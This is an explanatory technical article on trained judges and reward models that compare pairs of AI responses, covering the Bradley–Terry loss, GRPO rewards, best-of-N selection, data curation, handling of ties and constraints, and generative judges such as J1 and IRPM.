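# Trained judges for comparing pairs of AI responses: design, agreement with people, ties and constraint-following

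## What a judge of response pairs is and what it is used for

A judge is a model that scores a language model's responses to a prompt or picks the better of two. Developers rely on judges because training and testing a language model produces far more text than people could read. They make a trained judge by fitting a model's weights to preference data, a large set of earlier comparisons. A prompted judge is a general model, such as GPT-5, given a prompt that describes the judging task. Findings about prompted judges may not hold for trained ones.

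The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. Suppose the prompt is "Explain in at most 20 words why the sky is blue." Response A is "Sunlight contains every colour, but air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths far more strongly than long red ones, so blue light reaches your eyes from every part of the sky." Response B is "Air scatters blue light more than red light, so the sky looks blue." A is the better explanation, but at 30 words it exceeds the limit. B is within the limit at 13 words but leaves out most of the physics.

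A reader who needs a caption for a small box will pick B, since A does not fit. A reader who takes "at most 20 words" as a loose request for brevity may well pick A. A third may decide that each response fails in one respect and call a tie, meaning that neither is better. None of them has misread the prompt, because it doesn't say how much breaking the limit should count against a response. A judge can check whether a response meets the constraint (an explicit requirement, here the word limit) by counting words, but counting doesn't settle how much the constraint should weigh against good writing. Benchmark builders often fix that weighting in advance. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, added constraints to real user prompts, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and accepted only the response that obeyed, a rule under which B wins.

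Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952, and developers later used it to train reward models on human preferences. When models like GPT-4 arrived, researchers began prompting them as judges, and soon found that their verdicts were biased by the position and length of a response and in favour of the judge's own writing. Developers then fine-tuned judges that write out their verdicts, as Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*. They trained the early ones to imitate a stronger model's judgments, but now train many with reinforcement learning.

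### Three uses

In reinforcement learning, the judge supplies the reward. The model in training, called the policy, writes a group of responses to one prompt, the judge scores each of them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, computes an "advantage" for each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training therefore requires a number for every response, not just a verdict that A beats B. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) require that the better response get the higher reward and that the gap between two rewards be proportional to the gap in quality.

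A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still make training very slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward model barely separates the responses the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time to a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. They also showed that the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice when they trained a policy against 17 different reward models. Reward models with decent scores on their benchmark produced policies about as good as those with high scores did, but results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from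 different model lineages.

In best-of-N selection, the developer generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest, without changing the policy's weights. Only the judge's top choice for each prompt matters. Accuracy on a good benchmark predicts the quality of these choices fairly well. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the results.

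A correlation over all responses to all prompts is a much worse guide to how well a judge chooses among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) prompted GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. 74% of the variance in its scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Choosing by the judge's score captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved. Tied scores caused part of the shortfall. In Landesberg's illustration, four responses have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and its expected quality is about 0.74.

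The remaining use is comparing models, usually by win rate, which is the share of prompts on which one model's response beats the other's. For this use, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number. Suppose two models are equally good and a judge is 90% accurate, so it errs on 10 of 100 pairs. The win rate stays at 50% if five errors favour each model, but if all ten favour the same model, that model appears to win 60 to 40.

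*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in 48 judges, made up of eight trained reward models and ten general models prompted in four ways each. The judges scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts. Judges that did better on single pairs did not always rank the systems better, though some trained reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked them about as well as much larger prompted models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested only prompted judges and found a wider spread. Five models re-judged 4,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous responses. Each judge's ranking of nine systems was compared with the voters' ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The judge with the lowest value, OpenAI's GPT-6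 Luna, favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did, a lopsided error of the kind that distorts win rates.

### Scalar or generative, pointwise or pairwise

Judges differ in two main ways, which *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) calls reward formulation and scoring scheme. Reward formulation is the kind of output a judge produces. A scalar reward model is typically a language model with a new last layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. To judge a pair, it scores each response and compares the two numbers, whose difference is called the margin. A generative judge writes its verdict or scores as text, usually after some written reasoning.

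The scoring scheme determines whether the judge receives one response at a time (pointwise) or both at once (pairwise). The two distinctions are independent, so all four combinations are possible.

| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Scalar** | One number per response; the higher number wins | One number for the pair, such as the probability that A is better |
| **Generative** | A written critique of one response, ending in a score | A written comparison, ending in a choice of A or B |

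Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a scalar model returns the same number however often it runs, while a generative judge can produce several different critiques whose scores the developer adds up. A pairwise judge can hardly rate a response without another to compare it with. Using one to produce rewards also takes a lot of computation, because scoring each response can mean comparing every pair in the group, as Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM*. Eight responses make 28 pairs and 64 make 2,016, while a pointwise judge would need 8 and 64 scores.

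Pairwise judging distinguishes between responses more finely than scoring each one separately. Landesberg tested both methods on 7,000 pairs with the same prompted GPT-5. Separate scores left 59.8% of the pairs tied, while asking directly which response was better left 3.9% tied. When choosing between two responses, the judge captured 21.1% of the possible gain with separate scores and 61.2% with direct comparison. (The set included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which inflate both figures.) Much of the trouble with the separate scores therefore came from the scoring, not from an inability to tell the responses apart.

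Trained judges' advantage in ranking has been hard to carry over into reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative judge on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative judge was clearly better at picking the winner of a pair, but it lost most of that lead when the probability it gave to its verdict was used as the reward. They attribute this to the probability often collapsing after written reasoning, so that it no longer reflects how far apart the two responses are. They proposed rewarding each sampled response for the number of other samples it beats. Song and colleagues instead trained a generative judge to score single responses, using only preference pairs as data.

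Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between pointwise and pairwise judges. Liu and colleagues call their trained judge, DeepSeek-GRM, pointwise because it writes a separate score for each response, while Song and colleagues list it as pairwise. Because it can read several responses together, it is vulnerable to position bias, as pairwise judges are. This is a tendency to favour the response shown first or the one shown second, and the developers shuffle the responses to guard against it.

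### The Bradley–Terry model

To train a scalar reward model on preference pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects two scores with one label. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. With s(A) and s(B) for the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

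The probability depends only on the margin between the two scores, so scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give the same probability as 12.0 and 11.0. The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled winner, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

Suppose the reward model gives Response A, the fuller account of the blue sky, a score of 2.0 and Response B a score of 1.0. The margin is 1.0, so the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the label favours A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If it favours B, which had a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. With a margin of 3.0 in A's favour, the loss on an A label would fall to 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the margin further would always reduce it.

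The probabilities for A and B add up to one, so the formula has no outcome for a tie. Equal scores give each response a probability of 0.5, which predicts that half the readers will choose A and half will choose B. That prediction fits the sky example if readers split over the word limit, but it doesn't describe a pair that every reader calls a tie. A developer with tied pairs in the data must drop them, force a winner or use an extended formula that includes ties.

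### Where the labels come from

People are the obvious source of labels, since the judge is usually meant to predict their preferences. But a single vote records only what one person preferred, and that person may not have counted the words or checked the facts. In Han and Kim's data, three low-cost prompted judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the pairs where each judge named a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or those voters may have chosen responses that most readers would have thought worse. One vote per pair is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Close rankings can depend on very few such votes. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the human preferences was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

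Stronger models label faster and in bulk. One of the datasets Malik and colleagues used to train their reward models contains 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o. A judge trained on such labels can learn the labeller's biases as well as its competence. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that some of this preference is deserved, because a more capable model may have written the better answer. Li et al. (2026) document in *Preference Leakage* that model judges also favour "student" models related to them. Better answers are a weaker explanation for that bias.

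A program can label the pairs when answers are checkable. Xu and colleagues sampled up to 20 responses per question from a pool of 12 models, graded each against a known answer, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. They also made pairs by deliberately damaging good material, for instance by adding a superfluous argument to a correct function call. These labels are consistent but cover only what the program tests. A word counter would pass Response B, but it would also pass a 13-word sentence claiming that the sky reflects the sea. Malik and colleagues therefore checked by hand that responses that met a constraint had not become worse in other ways.

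Programs can also misjudge what they test. Software that compares strings of characters may reject a correct mathematical answer because its format is unexpected. Malik and colleagues manually verified every item in their mathematics set because extracting the final answer was so brittle. When Xu and colleagues replaced string matching with a trained judge as the source of reward in reinforcement learning, the resulting models performed up to 14.1% better.

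## Training a reward model that gives each response a score

A scalar reward model starts as a language model, usually one that already follows instructions. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt and response, the network computes a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. A language model's output layer turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. The developer replaces that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. The sum at the last token is the response's score.

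For each preference pair, the developer runs the prompt through the network twice, once with the preferred response and once with the rejected one. The two scores go into the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down. The size of the push equals the probability the model assigned to the rejected response being preferred, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing.

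The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a response that scores 2.0 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 on another.

### Base model and number of epochs

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models this way, varying the base model, the preference data, the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). They compared the models on RewardBench 2, where a judge must usually pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The final score averages six domains, one of which covers tied answers and has its own scoring rule.

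Instruction training before reward training raised scores considerably. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9. Those built on three stages of Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same raw model, scored 68.2 to 68.7, and the one built on Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Particular skills also carried over from the base model. A reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 71.6% on mathematics, ahead of the 69.9% from a Llama model ten times its size, though the larger model was better overall. Reward models also inherited a bias toward their base model's family, ranking its text somewhat higher than reward models from other families did.

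Developers have usually trained reward models for only one epoch for fear of overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch can help, depending on the learning rate. For a Tulu-based model at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the second epoch raised the score from 60.0 to 63.5, and a third lowered it to 61.9. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, each extra epoch lowered the score, from 55.6 to 52.9 and then to 49.8. A Qwen-based model gained only 0.3 from its second epoch, less than the 0.9 difference between two of their runs with identical listed settings.

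### Quantity against curation

Malik and colleagues' 270,000 GPT-4o labels were better for factuality, while 80,000 curated pairs from the company Skywork AI were better for safety and for spotting off-topic answers. Training on both sets gave a better average than either set alone for every base model on which they tried each separately.

However, adding more datasets soon stops improving the reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained one reward model on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined. It averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 they got with the best single dataset. They then gathered 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after two stages of cleaning.

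The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Annotators checked a "gold" set with help from search engines and language models, while language models labelled a "silver" set. The prompt for each silver pair included similar gold pairs as examples. A reward model learned from the silver pairs, and its mistakes on the gold pairs determined which kinds of pair the language models labelled next.

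The second stage needed no people. One of its filters kept a pair if the pair's original label agreed with a reward model trained only on gold pairs and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models.

Cleaning made a large difference in an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement over the starting model, whereas 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels of the rejected pairs and adding these pairs to the final training set raised the benchmark average from 85.8 to 88.6. In a spot check, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels.

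In a one-round test, filtering by people added 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. The gain from people depended heavily on how carefully they checked the responses. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1, and the full procedure, with search and language models, raised it to 3.2.

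Liu, Zeng and colleagues also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those their annotators couldn't decide. They noticed that benchmark pairs tend to have clear winners too, so benchmark scores are weaker evidence about pairs without one.

The best trained model averaged 88.6 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for the combined vote of the prompted language models that labelled its training data. The labellers scored higher on the two benchmarks of objective correctness and lower on the other five.

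### From benchmark scores to results

The 0.87 correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results comes from a favourable set-up. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the 16 responses, because stronger models got so many right that choosing among their responses revealed little about the reward model. *PRMB* (2026), an outside benchmark for counselling dialogue, reports a weaker rank correlation of 0.63, just short of statistical significance. However, it measured quality crudely, by similarity to a reference counsellor's reply.

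Reinforcement learning is harder to predict. In Malik and colleagues' runs with 17 reward models, the policy was Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, and the training algorithm was one called PPO. The policy began with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. (The best-of-16 column below covers a different set of tasks, so its figures are comparable only with one another.)

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
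|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, same prompt source as PPO (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on reversed labels (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, different prompt source (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the policy. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage. They advise developers to repeat a good reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

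The evidence for that rule is weak. It comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, and the mismatch was slight, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues got results that don't fit the rule. An older Llama-based reward model of theirs lowered a Llama policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 31.6, but raised a Qwen policy's from 40.0 to 45.9. Their new Llama-based model gave the best result for both policies. Shared lineage therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Razin and colleagues' result on reward variance suggests that measuring the spread of rewards on the policy's own responses is a better test.

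Accuracy also treats every misranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors don't harm policy-gradient training and others help it. For example, misranking two responses that the policy almost never writes should have little effect. Weighting errors by their harm usually improved the correlation with the trained policy's performance, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Accuracy may also miss benefits of a larger reward model. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters had similar accuracy on preference pairs, but training with the larger one produced clearly better policies.

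### What one number cannot express

If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. A group's majority preferences can instead form a cycle. Suppose one reader ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can reproduce a group's majority preferences only if they contain no such cycle, whatever formula connects rewards to preferences. In this example, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one.

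Matching the percentages as well as the winners is even harder. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the score differences implied by the preferences must sum to zero around any loop of three responses. If 73% of readers prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, A must score 1.0 higher than B, and B must score 1.0 higher than C. A must then score 2.0 higher than C, which means that 88% should prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, no set of scores fits all three pairs, even though the preferences contain no cycle.

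The General Preference Model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. It compares two responses using a formula whose sign flips when they are swapped (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 2026). With two numbers per response, one such formula for responses a and b is a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Three responses whose numbers point in directions 120 degrees apart then beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Reinforcement learning still needs a reward for each response. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a separate advantage for each dimension of the comparison, then combines them.

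A single score also merges different kinds of quality. In the sky example, a scalar model has to weigh explanation against the word limit in one fixed way for that prompt. Readers who disagree about the weighting produce contradictory labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, but they give no figures.

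A score also doesn't show how uncertain the model is. Two responses may both get 1.0 because they are equally good or because the model can't tell them apart.

### Predicting a distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) deals with doubt by predicting how likely each rating from 1 to 9 is. The ordinal probabilistic reward model keeps the language model's original output layer. A prompt asks for a rating, and the developer reads off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" and rescales them to add up to one. The probability that the preferred response wins is the chance that its rating is strictly higher, if the two ratings are drawn independently:

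P(A beats B) = Σᵢ P(A's rating = i) × P(B's rating < i)

Suppose response A has a 20% chance of being rated 6 and an 80% chance of being rated 7, while response B is equally likely to be rated 5 or 6. A wins with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, and there is a 0.1 probability that both are rated 6. Training minimises the negative logarithm of A's probability of winning, which shifts A's probability towards higher ratings and B's towards lower ones. Training requires preference pairs but no ratings.

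At inference, the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Using the most likely rating instead produced so many ties that performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%. The spread of the ratings around the average shows how uncertain the model is. A response with an even chance of a 2 or an 8 has the same average as one with a certain 5, but a much wider spread.

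The proof that Bradley–Terry is a special case uses a continuous version of this model, in which a response's quality can be any number, not just a whole rating. It assumes that the difference in quality between two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with a scale of 1 and a mean of μ, the difference between two fixed scores. The chance that the quality difference is above zero is then 1 / (1 + exp(−μ)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Bradley–Terry therefore assumes the same amount of doubt about every pair, an assumption the ordinal model drops.

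Predicting a distribution of ratings for each response doesn't solve the problem of cycles if the reward is the distribution's average. Suppose the first of three responses is equally likely to be rated 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second with probability 5/9, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. The distributions can therefore represent a cycle, but all three average 5, so the responses get the same reward.

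On the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the new ordinal loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered the score on each benchmark by 1.1% to 2.1%. This gain from the ordinal loss is consistent but small compared with the effect of data. The ordinal 32-billion model, trained on 130,000 pairs, scored 63.9, 66.1 and 75.6 on three benchmarks. The 8-billion Skywork model, trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million curated pairs, scored 77.3, 83.4 and 86.4 on the same three. Liu, Zeng and colleagues likewise found that earlier modified losses, tested on one 27-billion-parameter base model, had not beaten the original on average.

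The clearer benefit is that the ratings correspond to levels of quality. An optional extra step uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to steer ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. This step cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. It also makes ratings easier to compare across prompts than Bradley–Terry scores, so a developer could discard every response rated below 7.

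### Training on ratings or on differences between them

Some datasets include a numerical rating for each response. A developer can fit a reward model to the ratings themselves, with a pointwise loss, or to the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt, with a pairwise loss. Both methods produce a pointwise judge, which scores each response on its own.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when the pairwise loss is better. They assume that the true reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt, as when raters are harsher on hard questions. They also assume squared-error losses, bounded ratings with independent noise, and responses drawn independently for each prompt. For n prompts with k responses each, and a choice among M candidate scoring functions, their bounds on the error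 in comparing responses to the same prompt are, without constants:

Pointwise: ε + [(F² + FR)/n + σ²/(nk)] × ln(M/δ)

Pairwise: [F²/n + (σ² + FR)/(nk)] × ln(M/δ)

F is the largest score a candidate can give, R the largest rating, σ² the variance of the noise, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The important term is ε, the error that even the best candidate makes on the raw ratings. More data doesn't shrink ε, which can come entirely from the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one rating from another cancels that part, so ε disappears from the pairwise bound. The FR term also shrinks as k grows in the pairwise bound, but not in the pointwise bound.

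For linear models, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise loss is always better. If the responses to each prompt are much alike in the respects that matter, the model learns little from their differences, but it can still learn from absolute ratings by comparing across prompts. In a simulation where the ratings had no part that depended only on the prompt, the pointwise loss did better in every run where informative comparisons were possible. As that part grew, the pairwise loss overtook it.

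Lee and colleagues then trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations, with ratings from three existing reward models. Scorers trained with the pairwise loss chose significantly better responses for all three reward models once each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. At 512 responses per prompt, the pairwise loss reduced the shortfall from the best available choice by 10% to 24%. Ordinary preference data has only two responses per prompt, and whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss is still unknown.

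## Training a judge that reasons in writing before it chooses

A scalar reward model can learn from preference labels alone, but a generative judge also writes reasoning, and preference data seldom includes reasoning to copy. Most developers therefore grade only the judge's verdict. They have the judge reason about the same pair several times, then train it to produce more of the reasoning that ended in the right choice.

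### The J1 recipe

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained J1, a family of generative judges from Meta, on 22,000 preference pairs with no human preference labels. They built each pair so that they knew in advance which response was worse.

For 17,000 of the pairs, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model altered each prompt and answered the altered version, so the worse response was fluent but answered a slightly different request. For the sky prompt, the altered version might ask why sunsets are red. The other 5,000 prompts came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, and the worse response was a model's solution that reached a wrong answer. Because each pair is built with one response already labelled worse, a program can grade the judge's verdict even on an open-ended prompt. But the label is unreliable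 if the altered prompt barely differs from the original, since the response labelled worse may be just as good.

The judge reads the prompt, both responses and an instruction to set out its criteria, compare the responses in detail and, where it helps, write its own reference answer. It must finish by choosing A or B and cannot call a tie. Each pair appears twice in the same training batch, once in each order, so favouring one position brings no benefit on average.

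J1 learns through GRPO, which compares each output with others for the same input. The judge writes five judgments for each input, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning. If three of the five are right, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct judgment has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = 0.82 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.22. GRPO then makes every token of the correct judgments a little more probable and every token of the wrong ones a little less. If only one judgment is right, its advantage is 2.0, so a rare success on a hard pair counts for more. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that input.

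Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter consistency reward, which is 1 only when the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response gets half the possible correctness rewards but never the consistency reward. In the 8-billion-parameter judge, the stricter reward made verdicts less dependent on order but lowered accuracy in a single order by 0.8 points on one benchmark. The main J1 models use the plain correctness reward. Penalising wrong verdicts or adding a reward for the right output format brought no overall gain.

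Toward the end of training, most versions of the pairwise judge wrote about 500 tokens per judgment. They listed criteria, worked out a reference answer and rechecked the responses against it.

### What the training gained

Whitehouse and colleagues trained one judge from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and another from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and compared both with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge by Saha and colleagues (2025). EvalPlanner writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and then gives a verdict. It learned from the same 22,000 pairs as J1, but through two rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes two written judgments of the same pair, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. DPO is an offline method because it uses judgments collected beforehand, whereas GRPO is online because the current version of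 the judge writes new judgments at every step.

In the table, PPE Preference has 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs whose right answer a program can check. RewardBench is the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and is not swayed by attractive style. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge chooses the right response in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The RewardBench and RM-Bench figures for the scalar models come from Song and colleagues.

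| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 55.5 | 53.0 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Armo 8B, scalar | 60.6 | 61.2 | 90.3 | 67.7 | – |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
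| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B, scalar | 68.3 | 66.7 | 81.7 | – | – |

J1 beats its starting model on every benchmark, but the 70-billion-parameter judge gained only 0.4 points on human votes, compared with 7.2 on checkable answers. A scalar model less than half its size predicted the votes better. That model used 237,000 training pairs, and Armo, which beats J1 8B on three of four benchmarks, used a million. J1 therefore needs far less data, but it mostly learned from its constructed pairs to spot errors and departures from the request. The larger model learned little from them about what people prefer when both responses are acceptable.

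J1 clearly outperforms EvalPlanner at 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, its advantage is smaller, and EvalPlanner is slightly ahead on RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter J1 with an EvalPlanner-style prompt, and it performed about as well as the ordinary J1. This suggests the gap comes from the training method and not the wording of the prompt.

Some of J1's gain comes from learning to reason in general. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Llama models of both sizes on 800,000 examples of general reasoning written by its R1 model. When prompted to judge, these models scored 69.3 and 80.8 on RM-Bench, closing most of the gap between the original Llamas and J1. But they scored 30.5 and 46.0 on JudgeBench, slightly below the original Llamas, so general reasoning training could not replace training in judging on that benchmark.

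Judge training adds less when the starting model already reasons well. A later J1 model, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, averages 81.8 over PPE, RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Song and colleagues report that it improves on the same Qwen model, prompted as a pairwise judge, by 2.6 points. The corresponding improvement for J1 70B over its Llama base was 9.1 points.

### A verdict, two scores or one score at a time

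J1 has four versions. After reasoning, the main version gives only a verdict. The second gives each response a score from 0 to 10 and is rewarded if it scores the better response higher. The third writes both scores and a verdict, but only the verdict counts toward the reward. The fourth is pointwise, meaning it scores one response without seeing the other. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE.

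| Output | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Two scores | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| Two scores and a verdict | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| One response, one score | 54.9 | 53.8 |
| One response, average of 32 scores | 60.1 | 60.7 |

The three pairwise versions are about equally accurate, so a developer who needs to know how much better one response is can ask for scores and lose little accuracy. The pointwise judge appears much less accurate when it scores each response once, partly because it sometimes gives both responses the same score, which counts as an error here. Averaging 32 scores breaks most ties and brings it close to the pairwise judge, which scores 60.6 and 61.9 with a majority vote over 32 verdicts. The order of the responses also can't affect the pointwise judge's scores.

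In their 2026 poster, Whitehouse and colleagues report that a judge trained on both pairwise and pointwise judging outperformed judges trained on either alone.

### Pointwise judges from pairwise labels

Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 judgments, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A pointwise judge makes only 100. A knockout tournament can find a winner in 99 comparisons, but one wrong verdict may eliminate the best response, and reinforcement learning also needs rewards for the losing responses.

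A judge that scores one response at a time is difficult to train because people rarely rate single responses, so most available labels are pairwise. J1's pointwise version splits each preference pair in two. The judge scores each response separately, and both judgments earn a reward of 1 if the preferred response gets the higher score. This reward is noisy because a sensible score for one response can earn nothing if the judge overrated the other.

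IRPM, a method from Song and colleagues, reduces the noise by comparing groups of scores. The judge scores each response four times, and the program compares each score with the other response's average. Suppose the preferred response gets 7, 8, 6 and 7 (average 7) and the other gets 5, 6, 7 and 6 (average 6). The preferred response's scores of 7, 8 and 7 earn +1 because they exceed 6, while its 6 earns −1. The other response's scores of 5, 6 and 6 earn +1 because they are below 7, while its 7 earns −1. GRPO then compares each judgment only with the other judgments of the same response. When annotators had marked the preferred response as "much better", Song and colleagues required a gap of at least one point, which raised average accuracy on two benchmarks by 1.1 points.

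Training collapsed when the reward was the Bradley–Terry probability. That reward keeps rising as the gap between the scores grows, so the judge kept pushing scores toward the extremes even after it had the order right. Comparing each score with the other group's average avoids this, because once a score is on the correct side, moving it further brings no extra reward.

Written reasoning still helps when the judge outputs a single score. An 8-billion-parameter IRPM judge averaged 74.0 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench with a written critique and 71.6 without one. In reinforcement learning, IRPM used a quarter as many judgments as a pairwise judge that compared each of eight responses with four others. Computing rewards took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours in the reinforcement learning that followed.

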